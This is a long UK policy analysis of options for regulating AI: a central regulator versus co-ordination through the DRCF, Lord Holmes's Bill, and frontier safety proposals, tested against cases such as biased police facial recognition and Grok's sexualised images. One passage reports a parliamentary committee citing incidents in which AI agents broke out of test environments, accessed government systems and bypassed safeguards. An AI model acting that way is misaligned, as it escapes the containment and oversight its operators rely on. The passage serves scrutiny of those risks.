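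Breeze said the forum's members share what they know, explain the rules to companies, and bring regulators, businesses and campaigners together at events. The forum has also piloted joint advice. A company with a question that crossed several remits could get free, informal advice from the regulators together instead of asking each one separately, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025). The forum judged the pilot valuable to companies and regulators. In September 2025 it received £800,000 for a "one-stop-shop" library of digital rules, according to the DRCF's *News & Events* page.

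Most of this helps businesses to understand the law, and a company that understands its duties may harm fewer people. But someone whom AI has already harmed needs a regulator to take up the case, and the DRCF cannot make one do so. It is a voluntary arrangement with no legal existence of its own. It gives its members no formal advice or direction, and each remains accountable for its own decisions. If two members disagree about who should investigate a company, they have to settle it between themselves.

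The Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the forum "a small step" when it was new, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The committee worried that the forum lacked robust ways to resolve conflicts between regulators as their work grew. The forum has since done more, but it still has no power to impose a solution.

Its work on AI agents shows both its value and its limits. An agent can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, such as finding a cheaper broadband deal, cancelling the old contract and paying the new company. One mistake could concern all four members. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a March 2026 paper in which the forum examined how agents fall within its members' remits and where consistency will be hardest to keep. The members agreed that existing law applies to agents,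 according to *DRCF*, a note by the law firm Ashurst. A month later, the forum warned that agents were developing faster than ways to oversee them, as MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports. Both can be true, because a law may cover an agent's mistake without making clear which company is responsible.

The EHRC has the clearest responsibility for discrimination of any regulator, but it is not a member of the forum, the main arrangement for co-operation. Breeze said Ofcom had worked on a single project about fairness in AI through the forum and also talked to the EHRC, but he said the relationships between regulators had "different intensities". Ofcom and the ICO share an office, and they were working together on age checks and on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

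Asked whether the forum had gaps in its membership, Breeze said that four was "about right", partly because co-ordination gets harder as more members join. Four regulators form six pairs, each of which may have to settle an overlap, while the thirteen regulators that ministers asked for AI plans form 78. This is also an argument for a central body, which would need only thirteen relationships, one with each regulator.

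### One case under three arrangements

A video platform might estimate users' ages from their faces to keep children away from harmful videos. Its software might mistake Black 15-year-olds for adults more often than white ones, and the platform might keep the face scans longer than necessary. Ofcom would be concerned about the children who see harmful videos, the ICO about the scans, and the EHRC about Black users getting worse protection.

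The remedies could also conflict. To show that a new version is fair, the platform needs to test it on faces from many ethnic groups, but data protection law bars companies from holding more personal data than they need. Malcolm told the committee that collecting less data can sometimes make a system more biased. Someone therefore has to decide how much testing data is enough.

If the existing regulators were better funded, Ofcom would probably take the lead informally, because the platform's age check exists to meet Ofcom's rules. It could work closely with the ICO. The EHRC could afford to join them and might ask for test results by ethnic group. This could work well if all three agreed. But if the ICO thought the test data excessive and the EHRC thought it too small, only a court could decide between them, and the platform might have to guess how much data was acceptable.

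Unlike the DRCF, a co-ordinating body without enforcement powers would be a permanent organisation with its own staff. It could take the first complaint, choose a lead regulator and publish an agreed view on the test data. This option comes closest to the delegation Breeze wants. But if the EHRC had no staff available, or disagreed, the body could not open an investigation in its place. Parliament could partly solve this by requiring each regulator to follow the body's request or explain publicly why not.

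A single enforcer could investigate the whole case, choose one answer on the test data and impose one penalty. Alex Sobel said on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' news page that he wanted a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement". But to handle the case alone, that regulator would have to take over parts of online safety, data protection and equality law. Every firm that used both people and software would also raise the question of which regulator should investigate what. If the same platform had human moderators who missed harmful videos, for example, Ofcom would investigate the moderators while the new body investigated the software.

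If existing regulators keep their own laws, as the committee seems to intend, this example would involve four regulators. The new regulator could still decide how the developer should test the software, the issue the others find hardest to address, but Parliament would have to require them to accept that decision.

### Where scarce experts would work

The present arrangement spreads experts across regulators according to budget. Lord Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, argues that many regulators without AI expertise "look like no competent regulator at all". This is unfair to Ofcom, which has a laboratory for testing online safety technology and whose in-house experts have studied how easily people can remove watermarks from AI images. The criticism is more reasonable for smaller regulators, which may not have enough AI cases to keep one specialist busy.

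Funding each regulator separately keeps engineers close to the people who know the sector. Ofcom's engineers work beside lawyers and policy staff, which Ofcom says helps it recruit and keep engineers. The drawback is that thirteen small teams might duplicate work by each learning to test the same foundation model.

A co-ordinating body could employ specialists and lend them to regulators. The EHRC, for example, might borrow three engineers for six months instead of competing with technology companies to hire them. The DRCF (2026) made a modest start in its workplan by promising a shared Research Lab to co-ordinate its members' research. But the lab serves the forum's four members, which include some of the better-resourced regulators, and borrowed staff would help the EHRC only if it had investigators for them to work with.

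A single enforcer would probably build the strongest technical team, and could test a widely used model once for all regulators. But Ofcom, the ICO and AISI employ many of the public sector workers with the right experience, so the new body might weaken them in its first years by hiring their specialists. Ofcom could not give up all 60 of its specialists, because it would still need people who understand how platforms recommend videos. A central team makes most sense for foundation models, which concern many regulators at once, and least for products that only one regulator deals with.

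### What duplication would cost

Nobody gave the committee a figure for the cost of overlapping regulation, but an invented example shows how regulators could reduce it by sharing answers, whether or not they merge. Suppose the video platform needs 200 hours to answer one regulator's questions, and three-quarters of the questions are the same each time. Three separate investigations would take 600 hours, or 300 if the regulators shared the common answers. A fourth regulator would raise the total to 800 hours without sharing, or 350 with it.

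Regulators need legal permission to share confidential information. Before this inquiry, Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, asked for "information-sharing gateways". Computer Weekly quotes her as saying they would stop technology companies "running one regulator against another". Parliament could create more of these gateways in a short Bill, without setting up a new body.

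A single enforcer that took over all the AI work would save companies the most time once it was running. But it would need money for offices, managers and computer systems before it handled its first case, and staff would spend months moving files and agreeing which regulator was responsible for what. A co-ordinating body would cost less to set up, but it would add another layer if regulators repeated all its checks.

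Some overlap between regulators is also useful. If the ICO decides that a case is not a priority, which campaigners say happens too often, the EHRC or Ofcom may still pursue the same company under another law. If a single regulator enforced all three laws, no other regulator could step in when it chose not to act.

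## Other proposals for AI oversight in statute

People who want Parliament to legislate on AI disagree about what the law should create. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, peers suggested several designs. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted one set of principles for every sector and preferably a single regulator. Lord Harper opposed a single regulator but wanted a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles that are now voluntary. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent statutory body. Lord Young of Acton opposed any cross-sector regulator and preferred an international framework that Britain could begin negotiating with the United States.

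Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked for a commission first, like the Warnock committee on human embryology. That committee began work in 1982, and Parliament did not create the fertility regulator it recommended until 1990. Eight years would be far too long for AI, although a commission with a one-year deadline might be worth the delay. Lord Harper warned against a repeat of the Online Safety Act, where people were still discussing the legislation seven years later.

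### An authority to co-ordinate existing regulators

Lord Holmes introduced his *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* in November 2023, almost three years before the committee reported. The bill would require ministers to set up an AI Authority, whose main job would be to oversee other regulators, making sure that they take account of AI and deal with it consistently. The Authority would also have to carry out a gap analysis, which ministers have still not done, and co-ordinate a review of whether existing laws suit AI. Its other tasks would include monitoring risks across the economy, supporting sandboxes and accrediting independent auditors.

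The Bill lists eleven functions for the body, none of which is to investigate a company, decide a complaint or block a product. At the second reading in March 2024, Lord Holmes said he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024).

In the same speech, Holmes asked where people could go if AI wrongly kept them off a job shortlist. Under his Bill, the Authority could find that no regulator covered a rejected applicant's case and tell ministers, but it could not take up the case itself. In June 2026 he asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, what happens in a field with no competent regulator. She replied that regulation has to balance consistency against rules that suit each sector, but did not say who would act. The Bill would at least give the Authority a duty to look for such fields.

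The Bill repeats the five principles of the 2023 White Paper and adds others, including that businesses should test their AI thoroughly. Holmes's *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* describes this as putting the core principles on a statutory footing. But only the Authority would be required to have regard to them, so an employer that ignored the fairness principle would not break the Act. Lord Harper's short Act might have more effect on this point, because the regulators it would bind can already punish companies, though only under the laws they enforce.

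The Bill would require ministers to make regulations setting out companies' duties. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to have an AI officer responsible for keeping its use of AI safe and unbiased, and let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and confirm that they had consent to use it. Suppliers would have to label products that involve AI. The regulations could create offences and fines, but the Bill does not specify who would enforce them.

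These duties would be too broad because the Bill has no risk tiers, so a florist who drafts emails with a chatbot would need an AI officer just as a bank would. They would also be too narrow. A police force or benefits office is not a business in the ordinary sense, so it would probably not need an AI officer, although public bodies make some of the decisions that most concern the committee.

The Authority would also be less secure than the committee's regulator. Ministers could change its functions or dissolve it without a new Act, by making regulations after a consultation and a vote in each House. Lord Tarassenko had a similar worry about AISI, which he said a future government could close overnight. The Authority would be better protected than AISI is now, but a government with a large Commons majority could still get rid of it fairly easily.

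The Bill passed the Lords. At its third reading on 10 May 2024, Lord Leong, a Labour peer, saw "consensus about the need for some kind of AI regulation", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). The Bill fell two weeks later, when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the general election. Lord Holmes introduced a new version on 4 March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* lists only a first reading for it, which is a formality without debate, and it fell when that session ended in spring 2026. Unlike the committee, Lord Holmes has produced clauses that ministers could amend.

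Lord Holmes also cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, gave the Lords the same figure but described it as support for a regulator "with enforcement powers". If his description is right, the research supports the committee's design more than it supports Lord Holmes's.

### A watchdog that could block AI systems

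Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, published a proposal on 3 September 2026, eleven days before the committee's report. The group called for a watchdog independent of government and industry, with powers to block deployments and require audits.

If the Home Office wanted a chatbot to summarise asylum interviews, for example, such a watchdog could order an audit and block the chatbot's use until the department fixed any faults. Lord Holmes's Authority could accredit the auditor but not act on the findings. A watchdog that ministers could easily dissolve might also hesitate to block a minister's project.

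Open Rights Group also signed December's joint letter to the Prime Minister, as did Big Brother Watch, the Public Law Project and seven others. The signatories asked for a human rights-based AI Bill that would do at least five things:

- place binding duties on everyone involved in an AI system, from its design to its use;
- ban AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent oversight body with enough capacity, power and resources to hold organisations to account;
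- ratify the Framework Convention;
- contain no exceptions or exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The first four demands are close to what the committee wants. The fifth is the most demanding, because governments usually exempt national security from laws of this kind, and the Convention allows them to. A Bill that only implemented the Convention could therefore meet the fourth demand but not the fifth. The signatories would have to persuade ministers to go further than the Convention on national security, where they are least likely to give way.

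The letter is less specific about the watchdog than Open Rights Group's own proposal. The signatories do not mention a power to block systems, except through the ban, and do not ask for a single regulator or even a new one. Ministers could argue that a stronger and better-funded EHRC met the third demand. Ten organisations with different priorities can more easily agree on a broad demand than on a detailed design, but the broad wording also makes it easier for ministers to meet the demand only nominally.

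### Law for the most powerful models

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started from a different set of dangers, the security risks of AI. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials.

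Its members agreed *Guardrails for growth*, the first report in a series, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Their timetable was shorter than that of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had taken more than a year over its inquiry. This kept the evidence up to date in a fast-moving field, but left little time to test it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the most capable, or "frontier", AI models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It also identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

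Five of the gaps concern what the government can find out. It has no statutory right of access to models. Developers do not have to submit their safety claims to independent verification, produce evidence of safety before a release, or report incidents. Employees who expose dangers have too little protection.

Another three gaps concern control. Developers face too few controls on how they train, contain and use models inside their own companies before release. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's files for anyone to download.

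The remaining two gaps are broader. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and its arrangements for liability and redress are inadequate. The lack of adequate redress overlaps most clearly with the committee's complaints about the present system.

The members also state that "AISI is not a regulator". In the June debate, peers had disagreed about whether voluntary testing was enough. Lord Young said that Anthropic had referred its Claude Mythos model to AISI for testing, which he took as a sign that companies have a commercial incentive to prioritise safety. Anthropic had chosen not to release the model to the public, but Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, feared that a company more interested in profit might choose differently. Lord Watson's argument is stronger, because one company's co-operation is good evidence that voluntary testing can work but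 little evidence of what a less willing company would do.

Developers currently show AISI models voluntarily, and they might share less if it became a regulator that could punish them. Lord Tarassenko would avoid this by giving AISI a statutory duty to test advanced systems and advise the government and Parliament. Ministers would act on its advice, if necessary by using powers to change the law through regulations. This would make AISI harder to close down without making it responsible for bans.

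The report lists the lack of a power to halt deployment as one of ten gaps, but its summary does not name a body to hold that power. In the summary, the members say that decisions about acceptable risks must "ultimately rest with Government", which would answer to Parliament for them. That suggests ministers would set the limits, but either a minister or a regulator could apply them to a particular model.

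The choice between a minister and an independent regulator would matter when a model was about to be released. A minister could weigh secret intelligence and relations with the United States, and MPs could question the decision. But a minister might hesitate to offend a company planning to build data centres in Britain. An independent regulator would be less exposed to that pressure, though voters could not directly remove the people who ran it.

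Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in mid-October. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, it could largely close the gap on access to models without creating a regulator, though foreign companies might still refuse to co-operate.

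*Guardrails for growth* suggests that frontier safety law may not be enough by itself and that five approaches may be necessary together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It asks the government to explain how these would fit with existing law.

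A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software would face the penalties for misuse, and the developer might have to explain why its safeguards failed. A woman wrongly rejected by recruitment software would depend mainly on the digital rights framework. The report's chapter on digital rights is two pages long, compared with fourteen pages on the ten gaps, so its account of how she would be protected is much less developed.

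### How the designs compare

The table compares the main proposals with the committee's. Open Rights Group's proposal and the joint letter share a row because they have similar aims.

| Proposal | Harms it targets | Whom it would bind | Could anyone block a system? | New body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | Mainly breaches of human rights, plus dangers from very powerful AI | Developers and deployers, public and private | Yes, the regulator | Yes |
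| Lord Holmes's Bill (2023 text) | AI risks across the economy, including bias and misuse of creative work | Mainly businesses | The Authority could not | Yes, to co-ordinate regulators |
| Open Rights Group and the joint letter | Breaches of human rights | Everyone from developers to deployers | Yes in Open Rights Group's proposal; the letter asks only for bans | An independent body, though the letter does not say it must be new |
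| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Mainly dangers from the most advanced models | Mainly developers | It wants such a power, but its summary does not say who would hold it | Its summary does not propose one |

The proposals differ more about which institutions should oversee AI than about what duties the law should impose. All of them would place some binding duties on developers. The government has largely avoided such duties by regulating most AI at the point of use. Ministers could therefore draft many of the duties before deciding whether to create a new regulator, although some body would have to enforce them.

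Lord Holmes's Authority and the committee's regulator could also work together or be one organisation. The Authority's gap analysis would show where the regulator needed powers of its own. Parliament could start with a co-ordinating body and add enforcement later, but supporters of the committee's plan might fear that ministers would never add it.

### How each kind of law could miss the other's harms

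A law on frontier safety has to define which models it covers, and most definitions would exclude simple software. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training a program that scores benefit claims on twenty factors might take fewer than a trillion (10¹²). If Parliament set a similar threshold, the program would fall far below it, even if it wrongly flagged thousands of disabled claimants as possible fraudsters.

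Even a model above the threshold could pass its safety tests and still discriminate, because testers checking whether it can help someone attack a power station do not need to compare how it ranks men and women. Testing before release also cannot show how each employer will use the model's scores.

Incident reporting could miss discrimination. A developer will probably notice if an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, but an unfair rejection by recruitment software looks normal on its own, so people may not realise there is anything to report.

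More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Because the ban would cover only superintelligence, it would not address ordinary harm from software that employers already use.

A law that deals only with rights could instead miss dangerous models. Lord Clement-Jones's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* would make public authorities assess the impact of their automated systems and meet transparency standards. These requirements could expose a biased benefits program, but they would not apply to a private company developing a dangerous model.

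Wider laws on rights might still miss dangers that arise before a product reaches anyone. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter from AISI that the Prime Minister read to MPs on 30 November. In it, AISI warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Building a model this way involves no decision about an individual, such as rejecting a job applicant or assessing a benefit claim, so there is nobody to notify or to make a complaint. A regulator that relied on complaints and disclosure might not learn of the danger until the model was already in use.

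Remedies after the fact work better for discrimination than for the most dangerous uses of AI. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant or pay her compensation. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons, and compensation would not undo the harm of an attack. Frontier safety law therefore has to concentrate on what happens before release. Discrimination also needs checks after release, because some of it appears only when an organisation uses the system on real people.

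Each parliamentary committee addresses both rights and frontier safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took its examples from uses such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, but it would also ban some very powerful AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included digital rights among its five approaches. The danger is that ministers will legislate on only one of these subjects. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The new clause on inspecting AI companies suggests that frontier safety may come first.

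Parliament could draft some powers widely enough to let a team with access to a foundation model test it for both dangerous abilities and bias. But public bodies can use their powers only for the purposes Parliament has given them, and the new clause is in a cyber security Bill. Unless Parliament also allowed officials to look for discrimination and share the results, the EHRC might never learn of any bias in the model.

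A single regulator for both kinds of harm could avoid that problem, but it would have to divide its engineers between them. A model that might help someone attack the power grid will usually seem more urgent than software that rejects too many older applicants, even if the software is already harming people. Parliament could protect the work on discrimination by giving it a separate budget or by requiring the regulator to report on it each year.

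## What known cases of harm show about gaps in the law

Ministers say existing law covers most harm from AI, while the Joint Committee on Human Rights says gaps in the law leave people without redress. Ministers have not produced a gap analysis, so the best evidence is what happened in particular cases. Five cases came up in the inquiry, involving police facial recognition, child benefit, benefit fraud, sexualised images and chatbots.

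### Police facial recognition

UK police forces share a database of about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, can use software that searches the database and lists the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every suggested match before anyone acts on it.

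Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the committee that the false match rate for Black women was as high as 9.9%. Her figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned and published on 4 December 2025. The laboratory took pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In just over half of the searches it left out the person's own photograph, so any match was false.

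A threshold sets how similar two faces must be before the software suggests a match. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 92% of the people who were in the database. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

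The 9.9% figure means that if police search for a Black woman whose photograph they do not hold, there is about a one in ten chance at that setting that the software will suggest somebody else, who is then at risk of being wrongly suspected. It does not mean that police wrongly suspect one Black woman in ten. The test did not include officers' checks, which should catch many errors, but the real database is about 100 times larger than the one tested, so it contains many more potential lookalikes.

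Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe internal documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and that the share of searches with a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that meant 3,500 searches with a potential match instead of 14,000. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later. Neither the council nor the Home Office would say which threshold the police now used. It must have been below 0.9, because the Home Office said the police setting found the right person in over 99% of searches.

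The ICO did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In a statement from their association, the APCC, some of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said it seemed clear that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

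The Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and data protection law all bind the police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by failing to check its live facial recognition software properly for bias. But a force can consider a bias carefully, as that duty requires, and still decide to accept it. A woman whom the software wrongly suggested as a match might have a discrimination claim, but she would probably never find out.

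The human checks were also less reliable than the Home Office had suggested. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match.

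The ICO has audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police paused its live cameras on its own initiative before its audit because of possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

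Ministers have now accepted that the law needs to change. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, calls the present rules a "vast patchwork system", which is close to the committee's complaint. It promises a specific law, independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The watchdog would take over and expand existing oversight roles, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Forces should be able to replace the biased software from 2027.

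The law on live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by, will come long after police started using the technology. Stephenson said they first used it in 2016. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's research office.

The committee's regulator would probably have changed the outcome. If the police had needed approval before they upgraded the database software in 2021, someone would have had to test it for bias first. The Home Office found more false matches for women in tests the following year, but the software stayed in use. The regulator could also have required a higher threshold as a condition of approval. However, the government's planned watchdog could do much of this without a regulator for all AI.

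### HMRC's child benefit checks

Stephenson's other example was HMRC, the tax authority, which also pays child benefit and had tried to find people still claiming it after leaving the country. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in 63% of the cases the people had not permanently left. Some had come home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland into Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight.

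In autumn 2025, press reports revealed that HMRC had stopped payments to families who had only been on holiday. HMRC had relied on Home Office travel records, and it apologised. At least 63% of the families it picked out had done nothing wrong on this point.

HMRC already had legal duties that should have prevented this. Data protection law requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and the ICO can enforce it against government departments. Parents could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, but they could be without the money in the meantime. The EHRC could do little for families in Northern Ireland, which has its own equality law and equality commission.

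A regulator with a power of prior approval might have asked how often people returned without leaving a travel record. It could also have compared the travel records with HMRC's payroll records, since a parent who is paid every month for a job in Belfast has probably not emigrated. That comparison could have found many of the mistakes before anyone lost money. But the regulator would have needed jurisdiction over the checks, and they may not have used AI.

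### The DWP's fraud algorithms

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used several automated systems to decide which benefit claims to investigate, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights received evidence about more than one. In October 2025, Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, told the committee that her organisation had uncovered one in 2019. At the same hearing, Silkie Carlo, who runs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, said a DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews.

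Carlo's figure shows that the system made many mistakes, but it doesn't establish discrimination because the errors could have fallen evenly on everyone. The clearest evidence of unequal treatment concerns a machine learning model that checked requests for advance payments of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. In late 2024 the DWP released its fairness analysis of the model in response to a freedom of information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Officials had found significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP defended the model by saying a caseworker always makes the final decision.

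That defence is only partly convincing. A caseworker can clear an innocent claimant, but she sees only the claims the model sends her. If it sends her twice as many disabled claimants as it should, disabled people will face twice as many investigations as they should, even if she judges each case fairly.

The public sector equality duty applied throughout, and the EHRC had powers to investigate but was short of money. In both cases, campaigners found out about the algorithms before any regulator took public action. The committee's regulator would probably have revealed the differences sooner, because the DWP would have had to show its test results to an outside body before using the model. It is less certain that the regulator would have refused approval, because it might have accepted the caseworker as a safeguard, as the DWP did.

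### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026 users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The problem came to light quickly because users posted the results publicly. Ofcom opened an investigation into X that month, and X restricted the feature.

The Online Safety Act applied because X is a platform where users share content. The Act requires X to protect users from illegal material, including intimate images shared without consent, and to reassess the risks before making a significant change to its service. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said in February that the regulator was investigating, among other things, whether X had properly considered people's privacy. If Ofcom finds that a company has broken the Act, it can impose a large fine. It can also ask a court to make internet providers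 restrict access to a service, though Breeze said Ofcom had not yet tested that power.

Ofcom's position would have been weaker if the same tool had been a separate app. An app that lets someone make an image but not share it might fall outside the Act. A person who posted the image elsewhere could still be committing a crime. Ofcom could pursue the platform where the image appeared, but might have no power over the company whose software made it.

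The women in the photographs also had no easy way to get compensation. Before the Grok case, tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs Glitch, a charity concerned with the online abuse of Black women, told the committee that the Online Safety Act criminalises sharing such images but offers victims little redress. The Commons Women and Equalities Committee had proposed a quick, cheap civil process, like one in British Columbia. Ministers rejected this, saying the Act already served that purpose. Their answer does little for individual victims, because Ofcom would not settle their complaints.

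This case supports the committee's argument for checks on developers better than the other four do. A tester could have found the fault in minutes by asking Grok to undress someone in a photograph. A regulator with the power to approve systems in advance would probably have prevented much of the harm, if Parliament had put image generators in the high-risk tier. It would have done less for victims afterwards, because the committee's summary does not propose that the regulator award compensation.

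### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The Act covers services where users share content, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content fits none of these. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act already covered much of the risk from chatbots, but that there was a "theoretical possibility" of gaps.

Lord Alton replied that people had asked AI how to kill themselves, and that one young person had then done so. Narayan called this horrific. He clarified that the bereaved families he and the Secretary of State had met had lost relatives after harmful experiences online in general, not with chatbots. Their testimony is therefore not evidence of how many people chatbots have harmed.

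This case shows a gap in the law. If a chatbot that encouraged self-harm fell outside the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could not use the Act against its developer. The ICO could act if the company had misused personal data, and a bereaved family could sue for negligence, but neither route would impose a general duty to make the chatbot safe.

ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. More than two years later, ministers sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to extend the Act to chatbots it didn't already cover. Parliament has since passed the Bill, but when Ofcom published its strategy for 2026/27, ministers still had to make the detailed regulations.

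Both sides can cite this case. Ministers found a gap and began to close it through an existing regulator, as they said they would. But this took years, even in the part of AI regulation that ministers were watching most closely. An AI Act covering every sector would have applied to these chatbots whether or not they searched the web, and the regulator the committee proposes could have written a code for them without waiting for another Bill. If ministers use their new powers fully, however, the committee's proposal may make little further difference to people who use these chatbots.

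### Which failures were gaps in the law

The five cases went wrong for different reasons, and an AI Bill would fix some of these problems better than others. The law may place no suitable duty on the company or public body that causes the harm. There may be a duty, but no regulator with the power to inspect or stop the system in time. A regulator may have the power but not use it, or not know that it should use it. An organisation may also make a bad decision that the law allows, or that it should know is unlawful.

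| Case | Missing law | Missing powers | Weak enforcement | Poor policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | No specific Act on police use | No regulator could veto the software | The ICO did not know about the bias for 14 months | Police went back to a setting they knew was biased |
| HMRC | Little sign of this | No regulator had to approve the checks | No regulator prevented the errors | HMRC trusted incomplete travel records |
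| DWP | No general duty to publish tests for bias | No regulator had to approve the model | Campaigners exposed the systems | The DWP relied on caseworkers to correct the model |
| Grok | Separate image generators may escape the Online Safety Act | Ofcom has no powers over how developers build models | Ofcom acted after the images had spread | X offered the feature before restricting it |
| Chatbots | Some were outside the Online Safety Act | Ofcom could not use the Act against those | Little to enforce | Parliament left them out in 2023 |

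Missing law is the main problem only with chatbots, though it is also an important one with facial recognition. The committee's claim about gaps is therefore too simple if it means that nobody had legal duties, because HMRC, the DWP, the police and X all had them. The claim is much stronger if it also means that regulators lacked powers, because none could require testing before these systems affected people.

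A new regulator would not prevent poor policy choices either. Stephenson pointed out that the police in London had used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Even unbiased software would not change where the police choose to use it. The regulator could make approval conditional on where the technology is used, but it would then be supervising policing as well as technology.

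### Would an AI regulator have covered simple algorithms?

An AI regulator can act only on what its Act defines as AI. Almost any definition would cover facial recognition, Grok, chatbots and the DWP's machine learning model. It is less clear that the HMRC checks would be covered. Stephenson presented them as a use of AI, but the error she described could occur without it. A simple rule that flags everyone with a recorded departure and no recorded return would make the same mistake, even if applied by hand.

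Even under the committee's broad definition, a department could argue that comparing two lists does not require anything like human thinking. The EU's AI Act, which the committee recommends as a starting point, would help even less because it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. If Parliament copied the EU's definition, the new regulator would probably have no jurisdiction over a simple data match, even one that harmed many families.

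This objection is sound, and it supports Narayan's argument that the law should treat AI and older statistical methods alike. Departments might also avoid the regulator by switching to a cruder method, even one that was less accurate and just as unfair.

Carlo included automated decisions in her evidence because, she said, they are only a hair's breadth from AI. One of her examples was the A-level results of 2020, when a statistical model designed by Ofqual, the exams regulator, replaced cancelled exams and around 40% of students received lower grades than expected. Some students lost university places, and the harm to them was the same whether or not the model counted as AI.

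Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the committee that these systems produce probabilities, but that the people using them often present the results as certain. An official may treat a 70% chance of fraud as a finding of fraud, whether the estimate comes from a simple regression or a neural network.

Parliament could avoid the problem if it defined the regulator's remit by what a system does to people. The Act might cover any automated system that significantly influences a decision about someone's benefits, job or liberty. Lord Clement-Jones's bill on public authorities partly does this by covering algorithmic as well as automated systems. Similarly, existing data protection law's rules on solely automated decisions apply whether or not the software is AI.

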